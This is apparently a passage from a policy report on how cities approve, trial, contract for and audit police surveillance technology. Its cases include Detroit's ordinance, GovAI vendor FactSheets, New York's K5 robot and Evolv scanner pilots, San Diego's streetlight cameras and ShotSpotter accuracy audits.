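A city probably cannot get each person's consent to a microphone on a public street. If any resident could veto it, one objection would remove the service from everyone else, including Lakeisha Brooks, who told the council in June that her seven-year-old son would have died without a ShotSpotter alert. Someone who cannot avoid the street therefore gets a small say in a collective decision, and officials should not describe the result as that person's consent.

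Limits that no majority can waive are therefore more important. Detroit's ordinance, for example, forbids employees to use surveillance technology in a discriminatory way under any circumstances. But a resident who suspects a violation still needs a way to prove it and a court willing to act.

### Delay, police need and routine approval

These laws would have delayed the police in Eagan only a little, although delay is the usual objection to them. The chief gave the council his report on September 14, and if the city had posted it that day, lawful meetings could have started on September 28. If the police had written the report before going to the committee in June, there might have been no delay. Ramis Wadood, a lawyer at the ACLU of Michigan, accepts that the process burdens departments but calls it "a necessary burden" because it gives the public time to get involved.

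Police also say they need the technology. Assistant Chief Franklin Hayes told the council about a gunshot victim whom officers found alive after an alert, although nobody had called 911. This is a serious argument for gunshot detection but a weak one against requiring a hearing, since he made it at a hearing and won the vote. The ordinance already allows temporary use without approval in real emergencies. Secrecy is a better reason for an exemption, since criminals can read public reports too. Even so, Detroit police have published reports on an undercover surveillance van and a device that locates cell phones by imitating a cell tower.

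A more worrying possibility is that approval becomes routine. Council members have limited time and often depend on the department that wants the system for evidence that it works. According to Stateside Associates, San Diego's council voted on a whole set of police surveillance policies in December 2025, although it did so after long public comment. *New CCOPS on the Beat* (DeGroff and Cahn, 2021), an early review of these laws, found signs that they were giving the public more information and cities more control. The review is more than five years old, so it cannot show whether councils became less demanding once the laws were no longer new.

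The obvious test of an approval requirement is how often councils reject requests. Detroit's ordinance requires an annual count from the council that should make this easy to find. But BridgeDetroit could not find the count online in 2023, and learned that the council would release it only in response to a public records request. The city's list still showed no such count in late November 2026. It had nine impact reports for 2025 and one for 2026, on subjects from bus cameras to ballot boxes, but did not give the outcome of any request.

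Some of these proposals do receive more scrutiny. In December 2025, the city published a report on lights and cameras in parks, along with answers to a council member's questions. In October 2026, it approved a $2.7 million contract for four parks (Tinsley, 2026, *Detroit Evening Report*).

Even a complete count of rejections would miss part of the effect of requiring council approval. A department may drop a proposal when it expects a hostile hearing, or accept a shorter data retention period to win a vote. Detroit requires a count of requests, approvals and rejections, but not of requests that the council amended or the department withdrew. Cities should publish those counts too, along with the changes that council members obtained. Otherwise, a council that negotiates many changes looks the same as one that approves every request unchanged.

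## Testing the vendor's claims: disclosure forms and street trials

Before signing a long contract, a city can check the vendor's claims by asking the vendor in writing how it built and tested the system, and by running a pilot in a real street, park or station. The council then doesn't have to take the department's word that the system works.

### The GovAI FactSheet

One of the most widely used sets of questions comes from the GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments that formed in 2023 and now has more than 600 public-sector members. Its AI FactSheet has 23 open-ended questions on topics such as the system's purpose, its performance and the data it was trained on. The coalition keeps a searchable registry of completed forms, and vendors generally have to fill one in before they can join. The coalition mainly checks that each form is complete and leaves governments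 to judge the answers themselves.

In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined what vendors write on these forms. They collected 39 forms completed by October 2025 and interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from government. Two researchers scored the answers from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive information), using a scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit.

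Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 forms got the top score on intended use. On training data, 22 forms got the lowest score. One vendor wrote only that its data were "collected with proprietary methods", and another mentioned "tens of thousands of images" without saying of what. In ten more forms, vendors identified the type of data but rarely its source.

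Twenty-one forms contained no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned a measure, such as accuracy. The numbers on other forms were hard to use because a reader has to know what the vendor measured and which examples it tested. One company reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test. No vendor used a public dataset, so a city could not compare two products. Some vendors answered the performance question with business benefits, such as a 70 to 90 percent cut in report-writing time.

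Vague figures would matter even more for street equipment. A claim that a gunshot detector is "90% accurate" could mean that it catches 90% of shots or that 90% of its alerts are real gunfire. A detector could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

### Why vendors hold back, and what the form is good for

The vendors told the researchers they expected anything they wrote to a government to become public. "Everything's FOIAed," one said, referring to the Freedom of Information Act, so a competitor could read it. Another wanted to keep its methods off the form because "that's our edge". Some companies could not answer the questions on training data because they had built their products on another company's model and had never seen that data. Vendors can also use the registry to advertise, and one small vendor hoped to "maximize the eyeballs" on its form.

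These reasons excuse the gaps on training data better than the gaps on performance. An error rate shows a competitor how well a product works, but not how to copy it. A company that builds on someone else's model can still test its own finished product. So a city might reasonably accept an incomplete answer about training data while refusing to go ahead without test results.

Kuehnert and colleagues argue that the forms are still useful for starting a dialogue. A city privacy specialist recalled a vendor that gave imperfect but honest answers because it "felt safe in the relationship with us". Vague answers also help staff decide what to ask next. If a vendor writes that it controls bias through "a mandatory human review process", the city can ask who the reviewers are and how often they overrule the software. The researchers advise cities not to treat the form as a technical evaluation,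 and to add independent audits, trials and other tests. They also suggest that governments share their experiences with products.

The evidence for this argument is thinner than the evidence on the forms' gaps. It comes from interviews, and the researchers did not measure whether follow-up questions produced better answers. They also partnered with the coalition's leaders, who have an interest in the form's success. Most of the products in the study are office tools, such as chatbots and permit-review software, and police vendors may behave differently. Private dialogue also leaves residents out, so if a vendor explains its error rates only in a meeting, the city should publish the answer in the impact report.

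### A robot in Times Square

A trial lets a city see for itself how a system performs, as long as someone records the results. In April 2023, New York's police announced a trial of the Knightscope K5, a robot about five feet tall that weighs roughly 400 pounds and moves at up to three miles an hour. It has video and infrared cameras and a button that connects passersby to a live person.

Mayor Eric Adams launched the trial at the Times Square subway station on September 22. According to the NYC Mayor's Office transcript, he said the K5 would work from midnight to 6 a.m. for two months, always with a police officer, and spend the first two weeks mapping the station. The city was leasing it for $9 an hour, which he noted was below the minimum wage. After two months, he said, "we'll assess the robot's effectiveness".

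Accounts of the contract's length conflict. Audacy's *NYPD unveils robots to combat crime; Adams vows 'only the beginning'* reports that a police news release in April described a seven-month pilot. Chief Jeffrey Maddrey said six months at the press conference that day (Contreras, 2023, *NYPD to Use Knightscope Security Robot to Help Police City*). The best evidence comes from February 2024, when the contract was still in force and the mayor's spokesman confirmed to the New York Daily News that it was for six months, with two left (Sommerfeldt, *NYPD 'robocop' no longer patrolling following end of pilot program*). The seven months were therefore probably an earlier plan, and the two months that Adams announced covered only the patrols. The K5 stopped patrolling in early December and sat in storage at the station while the contract continued.

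The city's inspectors never received the assessment that Adams had promised. They asked the police for information on the trial's outcome and got no documents, according to the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD) Issues Report* (2024). The only record of the trial that police supplied was a deployment plan dated October 6, two weeks after the launch, so the inspectors couldn't determine whether officers had followed the police department's published policy on the robot. In that policy, the police claimed there were no known safety issues, although a K5 had run over a toddler at a shopping center in 2016. The police told the inspectors that they had no plans to use the robot again.

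### What an hour of patrol cost

Officials said in April 2023 that a seven-month contract would cost about $12,250. The mayor's spokesman later refused to tell the Daily News how much the city had actually paid. If the city paid the full amount for 60 nights of six hours each, it got 360 hours of patrol at about $34 an hour, nearly four times the advertised $9. The advertised rate makes more sense for a robot that works six hours every night for seven months, which is about 1,280 hours at $9.60 an hour.

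The police escort cost more than the robot. Sommerfeldt reported that two officers had to accompany the robot at all times. West Side Spirit's *Robot Cop in Times Square, a Fiasco from the Start* (2024), a critical eyewitness account, gives a starting police wage of $27 an hour. At that rate, two officers would have earned $19,440 over the 360 hours, before overtime and benefits.

| What the figure includes | Cost per hour |
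|---|---|
| Lease, as advertised | $9 |
| Reported lease price, spread over 360 hours of patrol | $34 |
| The same, plus two officers at the starting wage | $88 |

Some of these assumptions favor the robot. It has to recharge for 20 to 30 minutes after every two and a half to three hours of patrol, according to Straight Arrow News' *NYPD deploys K5 robot to patrol subway station*. Popular Science's *NYPD retires big, egg-shaped subway surveillance robot* cites a security officer in the station who told The New York Times that he rarely saw it away from its charger. However, Adams said that the city paid only for the hours the robot operated. If so, 360 hours should have cost about $3,240, but Sommerfeldt reported that the city was paying for the full six months. A published invoice would show how much the city paid.

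Adams said that the officers would leave once the trial was over, so $88 is not a fair estimate of the cost of a permanent service. But because the robot never patrolled without officers, the trial couldn't show whether the unescorted robot the city was considering would be useful or safe from vandals.

The police left no account of why the city did not go on to buy a fleet of K5s, so the next city to consider one can't learn from their reasons. Not buying a fleet may well have been the right decision, and the trial was arguably a success because the city spent only a modest sum before making it.

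### Robots in parks, an airport and a garage

Proof News, a nonprofit newsroom, reported in 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting* that there had been at least 21 security robot deployments since 2015, and that at least 13 had ended. Reporters built the list from news coverage and calls to contract holders, so it is far from complete. Knightscope alone claimed 30 clients in ten states in 2023, according to Gothamist's *Robot dogs, tiny rocket ships will soon work alongside NYPD officers* (2023). Contracts also end for reasons other than failure, and cancellations attract reporters. The count shows that cities and businesses often give up these robots, but it doesn't measure how often the robots fail.

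Dublin, Ohio, began a two-year pilot of a Knightscope K5 security robot in a downtown park but ended it in May 2026, after less than ten months. A city spokeswoman said the robot had not identified any criminal incidents or led to any tickets or arrests. San Antonio's airport tested a Knightscope robot for a month in 2024 before deciding whether to lease one for a year for $21,000. The airport declined the lease because the robot had trouble scanning badges, finding its way around and responding to door alarms. A month was long enough because the airport was testing whether the robot could do specific tasks.

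In Salem, Oregon, three robots from another maker, Daxbot, patrolled a parking garage for three months. A police sergeant said complaints about the garage were "drastically down" after the pilot ended in April 2026. But the city had also installed traffic-calming devices, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the robots.

Knightscope's chief executive, William Santana Li, declined to discuss the canceled programs. He told Proof News that neither technology nor people can do everything, "but the combination can be very powerful."

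Knightscope's best evidence comes from Huntington Park, California, where police introduced a K5 robot in Salt Lake Park in June 2019. The robot cost up to $8,000 a month, according to contract records in MuckRock's *Huntington Park's new "RoboCop" stores pedestrians' faces, scans license plates*. Knightscope's press release *Robo-Cops Really Do Help Huntington Park Police Fight Crime* (2020) compares the robot's first seven months with the same months a year earlier.

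| Salt Lake Park, June to December | 2018, no robot | 2019, with robot |
|---|---|---|
| Entries of police activity | 277 | 249 |
| Crime or incident reports | 48 | 26 |
| Arrests | 11 | 14 |
| Citations | 120 | 38 |

The drop from 48 reports to 26 is probably real. If incidents occur independently, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in 50. The changes in total entries and arrests are small enough to be chance. The drop in reports could still have causes other than the robot, and the release does not compare Salt Lake Park with any park that had no robot. The citations are especially hard to interpret because officers decide when to write them. The police analysis that Knightscope published counts activity that officers started themselves, so some of the decline may only reflect officers spending less time in the park.

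These figures do not capture every problem. When a woman was assaulted near the robot, it emerged that its alert button calls and video went to Knightscope instead of the police. The police chief said the robot was not yet fully operational, according to an NBC News report relayed by autoevolution, but the press release describes it as fully operational from June. Knightscope replied that the robot's purpose was to deter crime by its presence. That claim is reasonable but harder to test than whether a button works, because measuring deterrence requires a comparison with somewhere else.

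The city council later voted five to zero to keep the robot for two more years, according to Rocking Robots, after the police chief and city manager credited it with reducing crime and nuisance activity.

### Weapon scanners in the subway

New York did publish some results from its next subway trial. In March 2024 Adams announced that police would test walk-through scanners from Evolv, which use sensors and AI to distinguish weapons from other objects. The city had good reason to do its own testing. Fortune (2024) reported that Evolv faced accusations of doctoring test results to make its scanners look more effective.

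The trial lasted 30 days from late July and covered 20 stations. That October, police released a four-sentence statement, which ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* summarizes. Officers had carried out 2,749 scans, of which 118 (4.29%) were false positives. A police spokesperson said the scanners also detected 12 knives, but the police did not mention finding any guns.

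The 4.29% is the share of all scans that set off a false alarm. The share of alarms that are correct matters more to an officer deciding how to treat someone the scanner has flagged. If each knife set off one alarm, 12 of the 130 alarms were correct, or about one in 11.

These numbers also show why a city should not accept "accuracy" as a measure of a weapon scanner. If the 12 knives were the only weapons that went through, the scanners gave the right answer for 95.7% of people. A useless scanner that never sounded an alarm would have been right for 99.6%, because almost nobody was carrying a weapon.

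The scans found no guns, but this result is difficult to interpret. Perhaps nobody scanned had one, but someone with a gun might also have refused the scan or used another entrance, or the scanner might have missed the weapon. The police did not report how many riders refused or publish any test for missed weapons. The sample was also small, at about 91 scans a day in a system with over four million daily riders. Even if the riders were a random sample and the scanners missed nothing, finding no guns in 2,749 scans would be compatible with as many as one rider in 900 carrying one.

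The Legal Aid Society, which represents low-income New Yorkers, called the trial a "failed pilot", according to City & State (2024). The results don't support the mayor's prediction that every turnstile would eventually detect guns, though they don't prove that the scanners can't. Police also left out how long each scan took and how many officers the scanners needed, so nobody can work out what a wider rollout would cost. As of that October, the department had no contract with Evolv.

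### A plan for a trial

A city that leases one robot for $12,250 can't justify a large research study, but it can write a short plan before the equipment arrives. The plan should be more demanding if officials hope to expand the system later. For a robot in a park like Huntington Park's, the plan would have six parts.

1. Question: The city should name the result that would justify the price, such as a 25% fall in incident reports. It should also check that the trial is long enough to detect one. Salt Lake Park had about seven reports a month before the robot came, so a two-month trial would expect 14, and chance alone could easily produce anything from 7 to 21. A trial that short can show whether the robot completes its route, but it would miss any effect on crime much smaller than a halving.

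2. Baseline: Staff should collect figures for the same months in earlier years, and separate calls from the public from activity that officers start themselves. They should also look at the trend. When the K5 arrived in Times Square, subway crime was already 4.5% lower than the year before, so a further fall would not have proved much.

3. Comparison site: The city needs a similar park without a robot. Suppose reports fall from 48 to 26 in the robot's park, and from 50 to 35 in the other. The second park's 30% drop suggests that the first would have fallen to about 34 anyway, so the robot may have prevented about eight incidents instead of 22. A coin toss should decide which park gets the robot, so that nobody can choose one that is already improving. Staff should count incidents on nearby streets as well, in case the trouble has simply moved.

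4. Error counts: The log should include false alarms, missed incidents and every time a person had to help the robot. Finding misses takes deliberate tests. For example, staff can press the alert button at random hours and time the response, which would have revealed Huntington Park's problem on the first day. With a weapon scanner, testers can carry dummy guns through.

5. Stopping rule: The plan should set an end date, after which the equipment is off unless the council votes to keep it. It should also list the events that end the trial early, such as an injury or more than a set number of false alarms. Officials shouldn't extend or shorten a trial because the early figures look good or bad, since small counts swing a lot by chance.

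6. Publication: Before the trial begins, the city should publish the plan and a date for the results, and get the vendor's written agreement that it can't block them. Someone outside the department that wants the system should write the report, which should give the raw counts and the full cost, including staff time. In New York, Adams called the scanner trial "very impressive" in late August 2024, according to ArcaMax, well before the police had released a single figure.

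## Writing the contract, from data ownership to removal of equipment

Once a city decides to keep a system, the contract determines what the vendor must do and who pays if something goes wrong. Vendors usually offer their own standard contract, but a city can negotiate quite different terms.

Four documents show the range, from a company's standard form to a city's own. The City of Sacramento's agreement for ShotSpotter is mostly in SoundThinking's wording. Flock's April 2026 *Master Services Agreement* with Dunwoody, Georgia, gives the city many concessions, although the published copy is unsigned. The City of San Diego used its own form in 2023 for cameras and license plate readers from the streetlight company Ubicquia. Knightscope's *Machine-as-a-Service Subscription Agreement* is the company's standard form for its robots.

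### Permitted purpose

A permitted-purpose clause limits what a city may do with a system. Boulder's 2022 contract with Flock allowed use "solely to facilitate gathering evidence" for lawful criminal investigations, according to Boulder County District Court. Dunwoody's clause is far looser and allows any "legitimate public safety and/or business purpose", including the prevention of commercial harm. San Diego's falls in between, covering criminal and administrative investigations and searches for missing people.

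A narrow purpose protects residents better, but it can give a city a reason to refuse them information. When William Freeman requested pictures of his car, Boulder's police declined to search for them, citing their "contractual obligations". A city can avoid this problem by listing audits, public records requests and court orders among the permitted uses.

San Diego also attached its police department's use policies to the contract. Ubicquia must follow them, including any changes the city makes with 120 days' notice. Ubicquia can end the contract if a change materially affects the company.

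### Ownership and reuse of data

In Sacramento, SoundThinking owns the ShotSpotter data. It may use the data to develop products and may sell aggregated data for research, policing or security. The city can copy the data for its own purposes but can share it only with other police agencies and groups that support victims or work to prevent violence. A university that wanted to study the alerts would apparently need the company's permission.

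Dunwoody keeps "sole and exclusive ownership" of the images its cameras take. Flock may not use them to train AI, even with identities removed, unless the city manager agrees in writing. But if the city orders a new Flock service, the order counts as consent for that service. Flock also owns the "analyses, reports, models, or other results" that its software produces, which arguably include a record of where a car has been, compiled from the city's images.

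Knightscope's clients own the robot's audio and video, which the company may delete after two weeks. The company keeps all other data the robot generates, and clients may not see them. These data probably include the movement and sensor logs that an investigator would want if a robot hit someone, so a city should ask for access to them after any accident.

San Diego's terms are stricter in some ways. Ubicquia must delete video after 13 days and plate images after 30, and may not sell the city's data even in aggregated form. But it gets a permanent license to use aggregated data to improve its products. A city could ask for the same limits, the right to share data with auditors and researchers, and a ban on AI training that a routine order can't waive.

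### San Diego's first streetlight contract

San Diego's 2023 terms followed a bad experience. In December 2016 its council unanimously approved a contract with GE Current for energy-saving bulbs in about 8,600 streetlights. About 4,200 of them would also get sensors, including cameras and microphones, according to the San Diego City Attorney's Office's *Report on Intelligent Cities Street Lights* (2020). Police started requesting footage in August 2018. Officials had presented the project as a way to save energy and count traffic, and nobody publicly discussed surveillance, Voice of San Diego reported in October 2020. The City Attorney's Office had pointed out that January that the ordinance mentioned public safety and the contract mentioned "photos and video", but both documents could have done so without any public discussion of surveillance. Tech Policy Press' *San Diego Street Smarts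 and Surveillance* argues that a close reading of the contract would have shown that cameras were likely.

San Diego's streetlight contract gave the city ownership of "source data", meaning the recordings and a coded description of what passed each light. GE Current owned the "processed data". A lawyer quoted in NBC San Diego's *Smart Streetlight Contract Gives Third Party Right to Sell Data* concluded that GE could use the video as it liked. The City Attorney's Office seems right to have disagreed, because video was source data. But city officials defined processed data too narrowly when they told Government Technology that it meant only the technology. In its report, the City Attorney's Office also counted the traffic analyses that GE derived from the city's data as processed data.

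Control of the cameras caused more trouble than ownership of the data. In November 2019 the City Attorney's Office advised that the city could stop storing video, at no cost, by setting the retention time to zero. Ubicquia bought the platform the following May, and the city's contract expired in June, according to Smart Cities Dive. City staff then asked the company to turn everything off. It turned off the traffic and environmental sensors but kept the cameras available to police for free, and the mayor accepted this.

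On September 9, 2020, the mayor finally ordered staff to cut off access. Voice of San Diego found that the cameras had no software switch and shared a power supply with the streetlights, so turning them off would have turned off hundreds of the lights too. Ubicquia blocked the city's access, but the cameras kept recording until at least October, overwriting the footage every five days. When a city manager asked for the retention time to be set to zero, Ubicquia's chief executive, Ian Aaron, said he would help "once we are paid for last fiscal year". The proposed new contract included $771,480 for that year.

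Aaron had a reasonable complaint, since his company was owed money and had no contract. But a city's ability to stop filming its residents shouldn't depend on a billing dispute. The contract should require the vendor to shut the system down on request, even after the contract ends. *Smart Procurement*, a guide for governments from the ACLU of Illinois, suggests asking vendors before a purchase whether the system will have a "kill-switch". A city could also test the switch during the pilot.

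San Diego's smart streetlights returned in late 2023 (Wray, 2023, *Three years after deactivation, smart streetlights are back in San Diego*). Under the new agreement, the council must approve the technology every year. Ubicquia can add features such as gunshot detection only after a council vote, and the system may not include face recognition at all.

### Public records, audits and incidents

Under San Diego's contract, the city will release public records unless Ubicquia supplies a "specific and detailed legal basis" for withholding them and pays to defend the refusal in court. SoundThinking's terms make even the price confidential by default, unless the law prohibits that, and the city must warn SoundThinking before a legally required disclosure so that the company can object. The company also promises to "vigorously resist" any subpoena for audio beyond the gunshot and one second on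 either side. This protects people talking near a microphone, but it also limits what a defendant can examine. Cities could also require the vendor to search its own system and deliver records before the legal deadline.

Dunwoody may audit Flock's compliance with its security, privacy and confidentiality duties, but this right does not cover accuracy, such as how often the cameras misread a plate. The contract also gives the city two useful controls: it can require a case number and a reason for every search by its own users, and it can stop all sharing with federal agencies through a single setting. If Flock removes either control without consent, it is in material breach. This comes close to the recommendation in the AI Now Institute's *Attach Strong Conditions to Government Procurement of AI Technology* that accountability conditions be legally enforceable and grounds for voiding a contract.

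Sacramento has no right to audit, but its police can see each incident's audio, original classification and any later change to it. An auditor could learn a lot from these records while the subscription lasts.

Flock must tell Dunwoody about a security incident within 72 hours of discovering it. The definition of a security incident covers intrusions and lost data, but not a misread plate that leads officers to stop the wrong driver. A city should add a second category for errors that harm someone or could have, with its own deadline and a written explanation of the cause.

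A model agreement can help, such as the GovAI Coalition's Vendor Agreement, which governments can copy and edit. A 2024 Carnegie Endowment article describes the coalition's standard clauses as critical to reforming AI purchasing, though one of its authors worked for San José, the city that led the coalition. The coalition advises cities to give the Vendor Agreement to purchasing staff and a separate AI Incident Response Plan to a cybersecurity expert. These people need to work together, because the city may not hear about an incident in time to respond unless the contract requires the vendor to report it.

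The European Union's model clauses for buying AI, updated in 2025, have a full version for systems that EU law treats as high-risk and a lighter one for others. Under the full version, the buyer can audit the supplier's compliance with all the clauses, including those on accuracy, a broader right than Dunwoody's. If a supplier finds that its system no longer complies, it must correct the system and inform the buyer. The EU clauses leave price and liability to the main contract, so a city that used them would still have to negotiate who pays for a mistake.

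### Updates, subcontractors and missed targets

SoundThinking can update its software as it likes, but it must give 30 days' notice before removing a major feature. If the company can't substantially restore the feature, a city that relied on it can end the contract and get a refund. An adjustment to the classifier could change how many false alerts police receive without removing any feature, so the company probably wouldn't have to give notice of it. Cities could ask for notice of any update that may affect accuracy, along with new test results.

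Vendors can also change terms that they keep on their websites. Dunwoody fixed the online terms as they stood when its contract took effect, so later changes need the signature of the mayor or city manager.

Subcontractors can leave a gap in responsibility. Under the City of San José's contract, Flock can use other companies for any part of the service and gives no additional warranties for the companies that host it. In Dunwoody, Flock is "fully responsible" for its subcontractors. In San Diego, Flock is itself a subcontractor, and the city's terms override Flock's license if the two conflict.

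The vendor may also change. San Diego signed with GE Current but later had a dispute with Ubicquia. SoundThinking and Flock can transfer their contracts to a buyer without the city's consent, so a city might ask for the right to end the contract if that happens.

Penalties for poor service can be very small. Sacramento's contract sets targets for detecting gunfire, reviewing it quickly and keeping the system available. If SoundThinking misses at least two of the three in a quarter, it owes the city a free week of service, worth about $10,000 across the city's three areas. The city gets the credit only when it renews, so if it leaves because the service was poor, it may get nothing.

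### Indemnity, liability cap and insurance

An indemnity has to be read with the liability cap, which limits the total the vendor can owe. Suppose a false gunshot alert leads to a wrongful stop, and a court orders the city to pay $500,000. The contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, $275,000. That amount is close to the $274,458 a year in the City of Savannah's *Authorize the City Manager to Execute a Contract* (2026), a ShotSpotter renewal for four square miles. Assume that the cap applies to the indemnity, that no earlier claim has used it up, and that legal fees are zero.

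If the indemnity covers only the vendor's fault, someone must first divide the blame. If the vendor's reviewer was 30% responsible and the officers 70%, the vendor owes 30% of $500,000, or $150,000, and the city pays the other $350,000. The cap reduces the vendor's payment only if its share of the blame exceeds 55%.

If the indemnity covers any claim arising from the system, the vendor would owe the full $500,000 no matter who was at fault. But the cap limits the vendor's payment to $275,000, so the city would pay the remaining $225,000.

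| Vendor's share of the blame | City pays if indemnity covers vendor's fault only | City pays if indemnity covers any claim | City pays if it covers any claim and has no cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $500,000 | $225,000 | $0 |
| 30% | $350,000 | $225,000 | $0 |
| 100% | $225,000 | $225,000 | $0 |

Sacramento's indemnity is fault-only. It covers injuries and losses to the extent that they result from SoundThinking's "gross negligence, or wrongful act, error, or omission". A reviewer who mistakes fireworks for gunfire has arguably made an error, but the city also accepts all risks of its decisions about how to respond to alerts, which gives the company a counterargument. The cap is higher than in the example: twice the annual fee (about $1.06 million) or the available insurance, whichever is greater.

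The indemnity in Dunwoody's contract has no cap, but it covers only data breaches and violations of data protection law, so it would probably pay nothing if a misread license plate led to a wrongful stop. Knightscope's indemnity is also uncapped and covers injuries "directly caused" by the company or its staff, but the parties might argue over whether that includes a collision with a robot. San Diego promises to cover Ubicquia's losses if the city breaks the law while using the system.

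Some agreements contain broader promises. In the *ShotSpotter Live Fire Test MOU* (2023), SoundThinking agreed to cover any injury claim in Columbus "arising from the Test". The test was a single event, which is much easier to insure than years of police responses. A contract drafted by the City of South Bend requires the provider to cover "any and all claims of any nature" that arise from its work, except those due to the city's negligence.

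A vendor can fairly object to paying for an officer's mistake. It does not train or supervise the police, and a city that bore none of the cost would have less reason to supervise them well. Cover limited to the vendor's own fault therefore seems acceptable if it expressly includes false alerts and wrong matches, and if the cap is high enough to cover a serious judgment. The city also needs access to the vendor's logs, because it will struggle to prove fault without them.

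Insurance matters because a small vendor may be unable to keep its promise. Sacramento requires at least $1 million each of general liability and cyber insurance, and the general liability policy must also cover the city. The section's title did not mention insurance in the City of Sacramento's July 2025 posting but did in the September version, so the city may have negotiated this late. Someone also has to check that the policies exist. The city clerk's copy of the City of Santa Ana's *Master Services Agreement* (2025) with Flock is stamped "insurance not on file" and "work may not proceed".

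### Leaving and removing the equipment

| Agreement | How the city can leave early | What happens to the data | What happens to the equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacramento and SoundThinking | For any reason, with 30 days' notice and a refund | City loses access | Company may remove the sensors "at its discretion" |
| Dunwoody and Flock | For a breach or similar cause, or if the city doesn't fund the next year | City can download its data; Flock deletes the rest and certifies this | Flock removes it within 60 days or forfeits it |
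| San Diego and Ubicquia | If the council withholds its yearly approval, among other grounds | Ubicquia deletes what is in the units | Ubicquia removes it within 90 days |
| Knightscope's standard form | For an uncorrected breach or insolvency; otherwise it owes the rest of the term's fees | Knightscope may delete it | Client returns the robot |

Sacramento's contract is the easiest to exit but has the weakest terms on removing equipment. If the city lets the contract lapse, SoundThinking can leave its microphones in place, and the city can restart the service later by paying a reactivation fee. The contract sets no date for switching the microphones off. The city may be unable to take them down, because the company owns them and arranged their locations with the property owners. The city should ask for a shutdown date, written confirmation that recording has stopped, and a removal deadline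 like Dunwoody's. It should also download its alert history before the contract ends.

Dunwoody's terms have the opposite weakness. The city can make Flock remove the cameras promptly once the contract is over, but it can't end the contract simply because residents or the council have changed their minds.

The sheriff of Skamania County, Washington, disabled all six of the county's Flock license plate cameras in November 2025, after a court in another county ruled that images from such cameras were public records. The cameras stayed up because the contract ran through December 2026, according to the American Immigration Council and IRIS's *Skamania County, WA Sheriff Disables Flock Safety License Plate Reader Cameras*. Residents driving past could not tell whether a camera was recording. A suspension clause could require the vendor to cover or remove disabled cameras and stop charging for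 them.

### The case for the vendor's standard terms

Long, uniform contracts can be cheaper. In *Flock Safety Contract*, Colon (2024) told the council of Franklin, Ohio, that the city could pay $2,500 a year for each of its 12 Flock cameras with a five-year agreement, or $3,000 without one. The agreement would cost $150,000 and save $30,000 over five years. But if the city had to pay for the full term even after leaving early, the agreement would be cheaper only if the city kept the cameras for more than four years and two months.

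Vendors also have a good reason to run the same software everywhere. They can send a security fix to every customer at once, whereas hundreds of custom versions would be expensive to maintain and easy to get wrong. But this is a weak argument against better legal terms, because audit rights and removal deadlines don't change the code. Dunwoody's data-sharing controls are also settings that Flock could offer to any customer.

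Small cities may have no lawyer who knows how to negotiate an AI contract, so a standard form at least keeps them from writing a bad one. They also have little bargaining power over a company that can sell elsewhere. The Federation of American Scientists notes that some government AI contracts last a decade or more, and recommends that states adopt standard clauses.

A small city can start by borrowing terms that a vendor has accepted elsewhere, and it doesn't have to rewrite the vendor's whole contract. Fort Bend County, Texas, accepted Flock's documents "subject to the changes herein" and set out those changes in its own *Agreement for Flock Safety Platform* (2024). A city with little legal help could do the same for the few terms it most needs, such as an off switch, access to records and a date for removing the equipment.

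## Measuring whether the system works: gunshot detection

A vendor can meet every target in its contract and still serve the city badly if the targets measure the wrong things. An auditor therefore has to examine the targets as well as the vendor's results. ShotSpotter is a good example because auditors in New York and Chicago, and several groups of researchers, have tested it. Between them, they examined whether it detects gunfire, gets police to the scene sooner, saves lives and reduces crime. The evidence is fairly good on detection and speed, and much weaker on lives and crime.

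### New York's formula

By June 2023 New York's police had paid $45.4 million for ShotSpotter, which covered about 90 square miles. According to the New York City Comptroller, the police and the company measure it against the contract's 90% detection target with this formula:

published alerts ÷ (published alerts + missed incidents + false negatives)

Published alerts are those SoundThinking sends to the police. Missed incidents are confirmed outdoor shootings that the system did not detect in a covered area. False negatives are shootings that the sensors picked up but the software or a reviewer dismissed.

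In January 2022 the company sent 102 alerts in Manhattan, missed 18 shootings and wrongly dismissed two, so its score was 102 ÷ (102 + 18 + 2), or 84%. If it had sent 78 more alerts that month, all of them false, its score would have been 180 ÷ (180 + 18 + 2), or 90%. The company would have reached the target, and officers would have made 78 pointless trips. The auditors did not find that SoundThinking padded its alerts, but the formula does not penalize false ones.

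The formula is also flawed because it counts every alert as a success, whether or not police find evidence of a shooting, but counts a miss only when police know a shooting took place. Suppose police confirmed 20% of Manhattan's 102 alerts, the highest citywide rate in any month the auditors sampled. The system would then have detected about 20 confirmed shootings and missed 20, a detection rate of about 50%. This is only an illustration, because the audit does not report how many of Manhattan's alerts police confirmed that month, but the 84% figure depends on assuming that unconfirmed alerts were real shootings.

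Even by this generous measure, Manhattan fell short in 8 of the 12 months of 2022. SoundThinking blamed noise, dense buildings and the type of construction in Harlem, then moved and replaced sensors. In the first half of 2023 all five boroughs scored above 90%.

The penalty of two weeks' fees for the borough concerned took effect in March 2022, and the police deducted it for the second and third quarters of that year. A vendor that failed in every quarter would lose eight weeks' fees, or about 15% of the borough's annual fees.

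### Confirmed, unconfirmed and unfounded alerts

Police classify an alert as confirmed when they find evidence that the reported gunfire happened. In New York, that evidence can be a gun, shell casings, video, a victim, a witness, an arrest or a 911 call reporting a shooting. Police classify an alert as unfounded when they attribute it to something else, such as firecrackers, and as unconfirmed when they find no evidence of a shot.

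| Alerts in New York, June 2023 | Number | Share | Average time police spent on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 122 | 13% | Not reported |
| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% | 32 minutes |
| Unfounded | 47 | 5% | 20 minutes |
| Total | 940 | 100% | |

Between 122 and 893 of the 940 alerts (13% to 95%) were real gunfire, depending on how many of the unconfirmed alerts were real. The police data can't narrow that range, because officers may find no casings even after real gunfire. The shooter may have used a revolver, which doesn't eject them, or picked them up, and officers may overlook them in the dark.

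People on both sides tend to quote whichever figure suits them. In February 2025 Brad Lander, then the comptroller, complained of "false positives" that sent officers to backfiring cars and other loud noises nearly 87% of the time. His auditors had shown only that police could not confirm those alerts as shootings.

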